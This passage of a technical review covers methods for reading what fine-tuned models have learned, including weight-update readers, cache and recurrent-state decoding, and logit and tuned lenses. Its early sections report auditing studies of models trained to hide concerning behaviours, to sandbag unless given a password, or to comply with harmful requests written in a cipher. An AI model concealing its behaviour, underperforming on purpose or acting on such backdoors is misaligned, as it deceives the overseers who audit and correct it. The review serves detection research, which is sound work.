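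The first training stage follows DIT but uses many differently worded questions instead of one. The second aims to reduce invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues hold back 10% of the behaviours from the first stage, collect the adapter's answers about them, and have a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. They form pairs in which the better answer scores at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points less. In other pairs, the better answer is the true description and the worse one describes an unrelated behaviour. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. This raised the share of correct answers on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of models.

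The researchers measured the effects of model size and the variety of training categories on Qwen3 models without the preference stage. On held-out behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct answers rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%.

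Transfer to unfamiliar models improved much less. AuditBench has 56 models with concerning behaviours, each trained not to admit to them. On this benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The 70-billion-parameter version did better, giving at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. An investigating agent that could use this version, chat with the model under investigation and submit ten guesses succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

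These figures depend on lenient grading. Under its instructions, the grader accepts "I sandbag on math problems" from a model that deliberately underperforms on number theory. It also accepts a report of problems with response length that omits whether responses are too long or too short. This leniency is reasonable for an audit, where a rough warning is useful, but it sets a much lower standard than recovering a stored statement.

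The adapters also report behaviours that a model doesn't have, often ones in the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. It mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% for comparable models without that behaviour. But it typically described a model that would get some subject wrong unless the prompt included a password, which matches the adapter's training examples but not what the two models do.

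Inputs were again harder to recover than outputs. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and for seven of the nine models, at least one guess included the compliance. The adapter never mentioned the cipher. During fine-tuning, the cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, and the models had learned to predict only the replies.

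Very small adapters work surprisingly well. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer, and adding one fixed vector in one layer more than doubled the baseline rate. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out information already present in the activations. If so, the method may work for behaviours but not for facts, because a general question may not activate a particular fact.

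### Imprint Reader: mounting an update and asking about it

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tested specific facts as well as behaviours. Their Reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B, and training adjusts all its weights instead of adding an adapter. Each training example takes four steps.

1. A temporary copy of the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, trains for 64 steps on eight question-and-answer pairs that express one fact or demonstrate one behaviour $k$. The researchers keep only the change, $\Delta\theta_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$, stored as a LoRA update of rank 16 to 256.
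2. They mount the update by adding it to the Reader's current parameters $\theta_R$, which gives a model with parameters $\theta_R + \Delta\theta_k$.
3. They give this model a question $m$ and compute the loss on a standard statement of the fact or behaviour,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p\,(k \mid m,\; \theta_R + \Delta\theta_k)$$

4. They remove the update and change $\theta_R$ to reduce the loss. The update itself stays frozen throughout.

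The questions come from a pool of 224 and contain no information about the item (their mutual information is zero). For example, a question might be a request for a summary of what the model has just learned, with no subject or field named. The Reader never receives the question-and-answer pairs that produced the update.

A quarter of the examples in each batch teach the Reader to abstain. Half of these mount an update of all zeros and half mount random noise, and the correct response to both is that there is nothing to report. A model trained without such examples always has to describe something, so it learns to produce a plausible description for any update. Chen and colleagues show that the loss on these examples fell quickly during training, but they don't report how often the finished Reader abstains on new noise or invents a fact.

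The facts came from eight collections of factual, scientific and reasoning questions, including SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept a fact only if the model could answer a question about it after the update but not before. Behaviours had to pass a similar check. This left 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours for training, and 100 of each for testing.

#### Two facts in a hundred

For each test update, the Reader produced 100 answers, with some randomness in the choice of words. Chen and colleagues counted an update as a success if a language model judged at least one answer correct. By this measure, the Reader recovered 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

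The rate for single answers is even lower. The 100 fact updates produced 10,000 answers, of which between 2 and 200 were correct. Someone without the reference statement would also have to work out which answers were correct. With only 100 items, the success rate for facts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, but the gap between facts and behaviours is too large to be due to sampling error.

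The grading was much stricter than in the earlier studies. An answer had to contain the fact's subject, relation and value, with any necessary qualifications, so a name or number alone failed. The 2% result therefore doesn't show whether the Reader usually recovers nothing or often recovers a value, such as "Paris", without the rest of the fact.

#### What a small likelihood advantage means

Chen and colleagues also ran a swapped-input control, measuring the Reader's loss on the correct description when it was given the matching update, another item's update or no update. The loss was 0.1255 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token lower with the matching update than with another item's, averaged over 800 questions. It was lower at all 12 training stages they checked.

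A difference of 0.1255 nats makes each token about 13% more probable, since $e^{0.1255} \approx 1.13$. Over a description of 30 tokens, the gains multiply:

$$e^{30 \times 0.1255} \approx 43$$

The matching update makes the whole description about 43 times more probable, a gain of 5.4 bits. That is enough to pick one item out of about 43 equally likely ones, while picking one fact out of a million takes about 20 bits. A description can therefore become 43 times more probable and still never appear in 100 attempts. The Reader might do much better at choosing the right description from a short list, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

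Even this advantage may depend on cues in the text being predicted. As with *LoRAcle*, the Reader is given the correct earlier words when the loss is computed, so for "The Space Needle is in Paris" it already has "The Space Needle is in" when it predicts "Paris". An update that taught the fact would make "Paris" more probable here even in a model never trained to read updates. Running the same control on the original Qwen3-14B would show how much of the 0.1255 is ordinary recall. The figure also averages facts and behaviours, so the advantage for facts alone could be smaller.

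The matching update reduced the loss by 0.2227 nats per token compared with no update, and a swapped update reduced it by 0.0972. So about 44% of the apparent benefit came from applying any real update, whether or not it was the matching one. This is probably because the Reader has learned to report no change when the update is empty, which makes every real description improbable.

Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the swapped-update control with written answers. This hardly matters for obscure facts, which are unlikely to be guessed by luck. But 100 attempts at describing a common behavioural tendency might occasionally match by chance, and the control would show how often.

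### The same update with and without a cue

A direct question could retrieve every test fact from its update, because the researchers had discarded the others. Questions that contained no information about the fact retrieved only 2 of 100 from the same updates. Because of the screening, this low score can't be explained by facts missing from the updates.

| | Direct question | Question with no information about the fact |
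|---|---|---|
| Model that runs the update | Original Qwen3-14B | Trained Reader |
| What the prompt supplies | Subject and relation | Neither |
| What the output must contain | The answer | Subject, relation, answer and qualifications |
| Facts recovered | All, by selection | 2 of 100, in up to 100 attempts each |

The linear memory predicts a gap like this. A question about the Space Needle produces activations close to the stored key, so the update returns a strong signal, but activations from a general request to summarise recent learning barely overlap with the key, so the update adds almost nothing. Behaviours should be easier to describe because they have to affect many different prompts. Their keys must therefore match something those prompts share, and a general question is more likely to share it too.

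DIT recovered Goel and colleagues' headlines well, even though they were also new knowledge. All those updates came from fine-tuning on the same request for a news story, and that request alone retrieved much of the content without an adapter. A single adapter could learn to imitate the request's effect and so activate every update. Chen and colleagues' facts each depended on their own questions, so the Reader had no common cue to learn.

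In this comparison, however, the direct questions went to the original model and the general ones to the Reader, whose weights had changed over 2,800 training steps. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the Reader could still answer the direct questions with the update mounted. If it couldn't, part of the difference would come from damage to recall rather than the missing cue.

### A weak reader, too little training or a missing cue

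The screening shows that the updates contained the facts, but the Reader's design could still be at fault. Goel and colleagues note that this type of reader can't compare the model's activations with and without the update, and that the reader's own changes may interfere with the update. Yoshida and colleagues built an adapter that addresses the first problem. At each layer, it receives the base weights' output $Wx$ and the update's output $\Delta W x$ as separate inputs, rescales each and combines them.

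They tested it on 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, most of which had not been trained to have a particular safety problem. The adapter had to classify whether fine-tuning had made a model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. It generally outperformed the standard design, including on new models and categories, so the design matters. Rescaling could in principle make a faint response to an update readable, but the adapter still receives only the update's response to the current prompt, and its task was to judge general tendencies. If the value holds only "located in Paris", the subject would still be missing.

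The updates may also have been weak. Chen and colleagues trained on eight examples per fact, with a learning rate one fiftieth of what Goel and colleagues used for hidden topics. This training was enough for the model to answer a direct question, but perhaps not a general one. The two learning rates are hard to compare exactly because the rank and training method also differed.

Too few training steps is a less likely explanation. The Reader trained on each fact about eight times, and by the end its loss was lower on facts than on the empty and random updates, even though the answers for those updates barely varied. Since it predicted its training facts this well but stated only 2 of 100 new ones, it probably memorised many of the training facts. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reports the same problem in DIT. DIT's loss on the training models fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while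 its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then declined slightly.

A more plausible explanation is that the Reader was trained on too few different updates. On hidden topics, the DIT score for Qwen3-4B rose from 1.19 with 4 training updates to 3.24 with 72 and 4.49 with 582, then levelled off at about 4.7. The Reader had far more updates than that, but obscure facts vary much more than topics. Boëlle and colleagues increased variety without any new fine-tuning by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the reader to describe both. When these averages made up 75% of the training examples, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points. That improvement is useful, but far too small to suggest that more variety alone would raise recovery from 2% to anything near reliable.

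The missing cue therefore seems the best explanation for most of the gap, although the experiments don't isolate it. A direct test would keep the Reader and the update the same and add information to the question in stages, first the field, then the subject, then the relation. If success rose sharply once the question included the subject, the problem would be finding the key, but if success stayed low even with the full question, the problem would be the Reader itself.

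## Reading memory states, recurrent states and key-value caches

Chen and colleagues' Reader probably missed most facts because its general questions did not produce the right keys. Memories that a model writes while it runs are easier to study because a researcher can record the keys as the model computes them, and the prompt shows what the model could have stored. Standard transformers keep these memories in a key-value cache. Recurrent models, such as DeltaNet and Mamba, compress all earlier text into fixed-size matrices, and hybrid models combine both kinds of layer.

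### What a key-value cache holds

A key-value cache keeps each token's vectors separate, so its items don't interfere with each other the way items stored in a sum of outer products do. The cache also holds no information that isn't already in the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) recomputed the cached values of six transformers from the residual stream entering each layer, and the results matched the cache exactly.

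Turning the cached vectors into text is harder. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) shows that someone with an unencrypted cache and the same model can reconstruct a user's input, for example by checking which candidate text produces the same vectors. Direct inversion works less well for deep layers, where a recovered residual-stream vector still needs a trained decoder to turn it into text.

A cached segment can also contain information from outside the segment. In a small test, *KV-Repurpose* (2026) computed the cache for a family name followed by a passage, kept only the passage's entries, and reused them in a new prompt. The model could reproduce the name, although the passage didn't contain it. Attention in the earlier layers had presumably copied the name into the passage's vectors before deeper layers computed keys and values from them. Content decoded from a token's cache entry may therefore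 come from any earlier token.

### Splicing recorded caches into a new run

A researcher can also have the model decode recorded vectors by inserting them into a new run and asking a question. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested this on 11 transformers of about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. A typical context was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They recorded the model's internal vectors on this context and on a second one with the names Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then combined parts of both recordings and held the result fixed while the model processed a question. The question stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the combined vectors.

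In one experiment, they replaced the residual-stream vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". The model then named Alice as Eve's mother and treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. If the vectors at "Eve" had stored "has mother Daisy", the model would have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The vectors at a name apparently contain the name and a role in the family, roughly as a sum. A perfect decoder applied to the vectors at "Eve" would find "Eve" and something like "the middle person", but not her mother's name.

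To find out how the model connects names and roles, Qin and colleagues removed names from parts of the key-value cache by averaging over prompts with different names. The model could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the first half of the cache and the values of the second half, but not with the opposite arrangement. This fits a lookup in stages. For "Who is Beth's mother?", the model would use a key containing "Beth" to retrieve her role, work out the mother's role, and then use a key containing that role to retrieve the mother's name.

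They then replaced only the values that supply Alice's name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. These answers contradict each other, so a list of facts obtained by asking in only one direction would misdescribe this cache.

These interventions show that the models use the stored content. But every question included a name and a relation, and the contexts contained only two short statements. The method tests whether a cache supports a particular answer and doesn't list the cache's contents.

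### Fast weights and the delta rule

A linear-attention layer replaces the growing cache with a matrix $S$. The plain version is the running sum of outer products described earlier, from which, as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) points out, nothing is ever removed. The delta rule corrects the matrix instead. It first looks up what the new key already returns, then writes only the difference between that result and the new value:

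$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The model computes the write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) compares this to the Widrow-Hoff rule, an early method for training networks by correcting errors. The gated version also multiplies the old state by a factor below 1 at every step, so older items fade.

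Take the two items from the earlier example, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ with $v_1 = (1, 0)$, and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $v_2 = (0, 1)$, and let $\beta = 1$. After the first item, looking up $k_2$ returns $(0.6, 0)$. The error is $(0, 1) - (0.6, 0) = (-0.6, 1)$, so the update is

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

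Now $k_2$ returns $v_2 = (0, 1)$ exactly, but $k_1$ returns $(0.64, 0.6)$, which is further from $v_1$ than the $(1, 0.6)$ that the plain sum gives. This step wrote the vector $(-0.6, 1)$ instead of $v_2$, so comparing the state before and after a token doesn't directly reveal the token's value. The comparison does reveal the direction of the key, because the change in the state is the outer product of the written vector and $k_2^{\top}$.

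Someone who has only the final matrix can read out only the usual mixtures of stored items. Querying the matrix with a value instead of a key doesn't help much. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) notes that this does not generally recover the matching key from a linear-attention state.

In large models, the largest component of the state may also depend little on the prompt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a hybrid in which 36 of 48 layers use gated delta-rule states, with a 128-by-128 matrix for each head. In the median head, a component along one fixed direction, the head's average value vector, accounted for 75% of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries). A similar direction dominated even when the input was random tokens. The model needs this component mostly as a constant, since replacing it with its average over other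 prompts raised the prediction loss by only 0.002 nats per token, whereas removing it raised the loss by 0.073.

An SVD of the raw state would therefore mostly return this constant first. Subtracting it leaves a more informative remainder, with a median of six directions holding 90% of the energy. Ma and colleagues found that recent tokens dominate this remainder. In the median head, writes fade over about 17 tokens, and only 28% of heads retain them for more than about 100. Reading early parts of a long prompt from such a state probably depends on these slower heads.

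### Failed storage and failed retrieval

When a model gives a wrong answer about its input, it may have failed to store the relevant item, or it may have stored the item but failed to produce a query that retrieves it. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, tried to distinguish these cases in a recurrent mLSTM with about 78,000 parameters, whose memory is a weighted sum of outer products. The model receives pairs of tokens scattered among noise tokens, which make up 80% of the sequence, and must later output the second token of a pair. Most training runs either stay at about 3% accuracy or suddenly rise above 90%.

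The test uses the stored key from the position where the model wrote the pair, rather than a query from the model. Aquino-Michaels multiplied the memory at question time by this key and fitted a linear decoder to predict the value token from the result. He then scored the decoder on new sequences. As a control, he used the key of another pair from the same sequence. Some of the models were trained with an orthogonalised read, which makes the directions in the memory more equal in strength before each lookup.

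| Models | Correct answers | Decoded with the right key | Decoded with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, ordinary read | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, orthogonalised read | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 solved, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 solved, orthogonalised read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

On this evidence, the failed models had stored about half of the associations in a form retrievable with the right key, but had not learned to form suitable queries. Storage was also incomplete, since the decoder worked much better on the solved models. The decoder can underestimate what is stored, because the solved models with an ordinary read answered more questions than it decoded.

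The decoder may be getting the value from the key rather than from the memory. It works only with the key from the value token's position, where the model has already mixed the two tokens of the pair, so the key itself may contain information about the value. The wrong-key control doesn't rule this out, because another pair's key would contain information about another value. The missing test is a swapped-input control that keeps the right key but uses the memory from a different sequence.

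Other results from the same experiments do point to retrieval. A delta-rule version spread the memory over more directions, with an effective rank of 9.9 instead of 2.6. It solved the task in 2 of 16 runs, compared with 3 of 16 for the ordinary version, so better-separated storage alone didn't help. Aquino-Michaels also replaced the model's query with the stored key during a full run, which might have let the failed models answer. But this reduced accuracy to between 19% and 40% in models that had solved the task, so the test is weak evidence about the failed ones.

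#### A memory that works but resists probing

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, reports what looks like the reverse. His model, a DeltaNet variant with two blocks and about 14 million parameters, receives 32 new pairings in each sequence and picks the right value from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. Yet linear probes recovered little of the value's vector from the state multiplied by a query, with a best cosine similarity of 0.167, compared with 0.104 for a probe fitted to shuffled data. The same kind of probe reached 0.894 when applied to the vector just before the output matrix.

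A state can hold information that the model needs even when probe scores are low. When Larson set the first block's state to zero before the question, accuracy fell to 3.4% or less in all three training runs. Zeroing the second block's state left accuracy above 99%, even though the probe had scored higher on that state than on the first (0.118, against 0.112 for shuffled data).

The first state can influence the answer only through its products with queries, so at least one of these products must carry the necessary information. That information may be in a form that the later layers have to translate, or at a token that the probe didn't use.

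| | Aquino-Michaels | Larson |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | One-block mLSTM | Two-block DeltaNet variant |
| How it writes | Weighted sum of outer products | Delta rule |
| Vector used to read the state | Stored key, from where the pair was written | Query, computed from the question |
| What the decoder predicts | Which token the value is | The value's full vector |
| Measure | Share of tokens correct | Cosine similarity |
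| Result from the state | 52.3% in failed models, up to 98.3% in solved ones | At most 0.167 |

The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies used different keys and tested different tasks. Identifying one token from a small vocabulary is much easier than reconstructing a vector, and a decoder could identify the token even from a result with a low cosine similarity. Applying the stored-key test to Larson's model would show whether the key explains the difference. Neither model is a transformer or was trained on natural text, so their percentages don't apply to large language models.

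### A city that stays readable in Mamba's state

For larger recurrent models trained on ordinary text, the best evidence comes from Wang and Reid (2026), *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They studied Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, in which each block updates a state at every token. For each block, they measured how small changes in the state affect the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 texts. The resulting matrix converts a state into a final residual-stream vector, which the unembedding matrix can translate into words. They also fitted a matrix for each block's residual stream in the same way. This method, called a Jacobian lens, uses no labelled examples of the concepts it is meant to find.

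Each test prompt requires an intermediate concept that is not the answer and may not be the next word. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how highly the concept ranks in the vocabulary at its best block. On Mamba-2, the state scored higher than the residual stream on all six types of task, including the order of arithmetic operations (0.795 against 0.460). Both scored low on poetry (0.101 against 0.029). On questions that need several steps, the residual stream scored 0.475, the state 0.557 and the two together 0.679. Scrambling the state's coordinates lowered the combined score to 0.431, so the improvement came from the state's content and not from having a second set of numbers.

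The recurrent state can also keep a concept readable when the residual stream doesn't. One prompt begins "The US state where the Space Needle is located", and the task is to say what lies across its northern border. Mamba-2 answered correctly. From the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state of block 28. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every block while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The prompt never mentions Seattle, so the recurrent state held content that came from the parameters.

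But this is a selected example, and another shows the opposite. On a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state's top 100. The model still answered correctly that May is month 5.

A broader test used lists of 80 words. Late in the list, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared among the top five predictions from at least one block's state in Mamba-1, and 6.7 in Mamba-2. The average for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, was 2.1. Pythia also keeps earlier words in its key-value cache, which the lens didn't read, so the lower number doesn't show that it remembered less. In Mamba, the state is the main route from earlier tokens to later ones, so it must contain some trace of the words. It is more surprising that a general translation into words can find that trace.

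It is less certain whether the model uses the readable direction. In one test, Wang and Reid replaced one intermediate concept with another in both the state and the residual stream. For example, they replaced Brazil with Mexico in a question, which should have changed the answer to Spanish. The Mamba models gave the new answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials, but they had answered only 20 to 27 of the original questions correctly, which limits what the test could show. With a different editing method, the models often printed the inserted concept itself instead of using it to answer the question.

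### Memory tables written by training

Some transformers have an explicit memory table whose entries are learned in training. A product-key memory layer splits a query vector in half and compares each half with a separate list of short keys. Each pair of keys, one from each list, addresses one entry, so two lists of 1,000 keys give access to a million entries. Engram instead selects entries by hashing the last few tokens of the text, and a gate controls how much of the retrieved vector enters the model's hidden state. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes the process of reading such tables as addressing, lookup, adjustment to the context, and conversion into an output that the model adds to its own vectors.

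Finding the key should be easier in a hashed table than in a feed-forward layer, because anyone can hash a phrase and look up its entry. Working back from an entry to a phrase is ambiguous, because hashing maps many token sequences into one table of fixed size (*TF-Engram*, 2026). Training may therefore have adjusted one entry for several unrelated phrases.

An entry need not store anything recognisable either. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) trained an image generator with its table fixed to random noise. Its FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, was only 0.10 worse than with a trained table. The rest of the network had evidently learned to work without meaningful entries. Language models may depend on their tables more.

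*User as Engram* (2026) comes close to testing whether entries decode into words. It writes facts about a user into individual rows of an Engram table and optimises each row until the model gives the right answer. The optimised row doesn't have to equal the answer's unembedding vector, so comparing rows with the vocabulary may not reveal the fact. The model recalled all the inserted facts when the table was in a late layer, but only 25% or 31%, depending on the model, when it was in layer 2. A row in a late layer has few layers between it and the output, which should also make it easier to decode into words. Because these facts were inserted on purpose, the result doesn't show what ordinary training puts into a table.

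More of the evidence concerns the addresses of memory entries than the values stored in them. *Lngram v2* (2026) tests whether the discrete codes that select entries carry meaning, and *MemoryLLM* (2026) finds that words with similar meanings activate similar keys. Neither paper translates the stored values.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) lets a model rewrite its table during a run, so each entry can be traced to its source. In a test that hid six-digit numbers in a long text, most of the entries retrieved for an answer traced back to the correct number. The analysis also shows the text around each number. A single entry could hardly hold that much text, so the analysis relies on linking entries to the original input. A reader without that input would still have to decode the stored vectors.

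### Output-matrix rows as memory values

The designer of a memory can avoid the translation problem by choosing values that already stand for words. Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, added a memory to Qwen3-4B, a transformer whose own weights stayed frozen. To make the model say "chef", the system inserts an extra key-value pair into the attention of layer 35 of 36 while the model generates the first word of its answer. The value is the row of the unembedding matrix for "chef", scaled to match the size of the model's hidden states:

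$$v = \alpha\,\frac{w_{\text{chef}}}{\lVert w_{\text{chef}}\rVert}\,\lVert h\rVert$$

Here $w_{\text{chef}}$ is that row, $h$ is the hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The values need no training, but the part that produces keys does. The model correctly answered 7 of 8 facts outside the training set using these rows. Wind had first trained a small network to produce the values. That network worked for all 68 training facts but none of the 8 new ones, because it had learned a separate vector for each training answer instead of a general way to represent words.

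With only eight test facts and one-token answers, this is a demonstration more than a measurement. It does show that a readable memory needs stored values with a known relation to the vocabulary. The system copied each value from a row of the unembedding matrix, so anyone can identify the word by comparing the value with those rows. The learned values had no such relation, although they worked just as well on the training facts.

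Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, paired two frozen hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 family with a delta-rule memory. The memory stores the average changes that a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" causes in the models' late layers. In the last sixth of the network, the unembedding matrix translated the stored change into "Pepper", which is only part of the fact. Halfway through the network, the median rank of the right word was about 70,000.

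Even with the right word in memory, the models used the fact properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the sentence was in the prompt. At higher strength, they often repeated "Pepper" over and over. The models could also reverse a preference. When Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" as the difference from similar sentences about other genres, the memory kept the topic but lost the dislike, and the model recommended jazz.

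## Fixed readouts and trained decoders of the residual stream

As with Jumle's memory, the unembedding matrix often fails to translate vectors from the middle layers of ordinary transformers. A decoder fitted on activations can correct much of this, but the parameters it adds may store part of the answer.

### The logit lens

The simplest fixed readout is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. Lv and colleagues used it to follow "France" and "Paris" through GPT-2 small. A transformer's final scores depend on the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and on what each later layer $j$ adds to it:

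$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{j>\ell} F_j\Big)$$

Here LN is the final normalisation, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix and $F_j$ the output of layer $j$. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, this gave sensible words well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the model's final word choice was usually near the top of the list.

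The result also depends on which token's vector the researcher reads. One test sentence used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the phrase again. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. "Plasma" stayed unusually readable at its first occurrence throughout the network. The model had probably kept the word there and copied it late, so reading only the last token would have missed it in most layers.

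### Why the middle layers are harder

A transformer can use different coordinates in each layer. *interpreting GPT* points out that each layer could rotate the vector before doing anything else. The model would lose no information and compute the same function, but the unembedding matrix would no longer decode the intermediate vectors correctly. The post suggests that GPT-2 mostly avoids this because each layer only adds to the stream, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes.

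Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token. The lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier, but the causes are not specific to those models.

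One cause of error in a fixed readout is that it leaves out the sum of the later layers' outputs. If those layers add a similar vector on every input, the final normalisation and unembedding matrix adapt to it during training, and leaving it out gives them a kind of input they never received. Another cause is that a few dimensions of the stream can have far larger values than the rest, and these dimensions differ between layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Even when such dimensions are excluded, the directions along which the vectors vary change steadily from layer to layer, and often sharply at the end.

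### Correcting the coordinates

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies a learned map before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the average of the missing sum, and the matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates. Each layer has its own matrix and vector. Training starts from the identity map and trains the lens to match the model's final predictions on ordinary text, while the model stays frozen.

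A two-dimensional example shows what $A_\ell$ does. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the row $(1, 0)$ for "Paris" and $(0, 1)$ for "Rome", but a middle layer represents Paris as $(0, 1)$ and Rome as $(-1, 0)$. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens reads the vector for Paris as "Rome". The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so both readings become correct.

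In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had much less bias towards particular words. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relied on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's own vectors. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

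*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a model trained so that its individual units respond to definite features. A tuned lens for each layer revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the raw unembedding matrix did.

### A lens that learns the answer

Now suppose that $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ stand for France and Italy, and that later layers look up the capitals. The same matrix $A$ still outputs "Paris" and "Rome", but now $A$ itself maps the countries to their capitals. We therefore can't tell from the correct output whether the middle layer already contained the capital or only the country. This could happen in a real model, since the value and output matrices of one GPT-2 head, which also form a linear map, turned the bare embeddings of countries into capitals.

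Belrose and colleagues reduce the risk by training the lens on the model's final prediction instead of the correct answer. If the model never gives the capital of some country, learning that capital doesn't help the lens match the model's prediction. But the lens can still learn a fact that the model will retrieve in a later layer. The tuned lens is therefore better evidence of which facts the model can produce than of the layer where it retrieves them.

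Training the lens on a different version of the model gives further protection. If fine-tuning has added a fact to a model, a lens trained only on the base model can't have learned that fact from the fine-tuned one. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for conversation, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the LLaMA lens's predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the Vicuna lens's did, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference.

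The Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid applied to Mamba, does not need correct answers or final predictions as training targets. It also corrects for changed coordinates by averaging the effect of the later layers, but this average may include part of those layers' lookup from country to capital.

### Training the lens on some people and testing it on others

A lens that has memorised answers should fail on items outside its training set. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this. It uses a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times. The block had 11 layers and 192-dimensional vectors, and was run four or eight times.

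They trained the models on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. Each biography gave a birth city, university, employer, field of study and birth date, all drawn at random, so no rule connected a name to an answer. They divided the people into three groups:

- **Group A (60%)** was in the training data of both the model and the lenses.
- **Group B (35%)** was in the model's training data but not in the lenses'.
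- **Group C (5%)** was in neither.

Massoli and colleagues used a separate lens for each loop, with the same form as the tuned lens. But they trained each lens on the correct answers, so nothing in its objective discouraged it from memorising them. A lens that had only memorised the answers would score well on A and poorly on B. If the wording of the biographies had given the answers away, the lens would also score well on C. A high score on B and a low score on C therefore mean that the answers came from what the model had learned.

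The score after loop $t$ compares the lens with a uniform guess among the possible values:

$$M(t) = H_0 - \mathrm{CE}(t)$$

For $K$ possible values, $H_0 = \log_2 K$, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the lens's prediction loss in bits. With 200 cities, $H_0$ is 7.64 bits. A score of zero means the lens does no better than guessing, and a negative score means it does worse. Averaged over the five attributes, the highest possible score was about 9.3 bits. The table gives averages over the attributes, mostly from five training runs per row. The last two columns show the largest values at any loop in any run.

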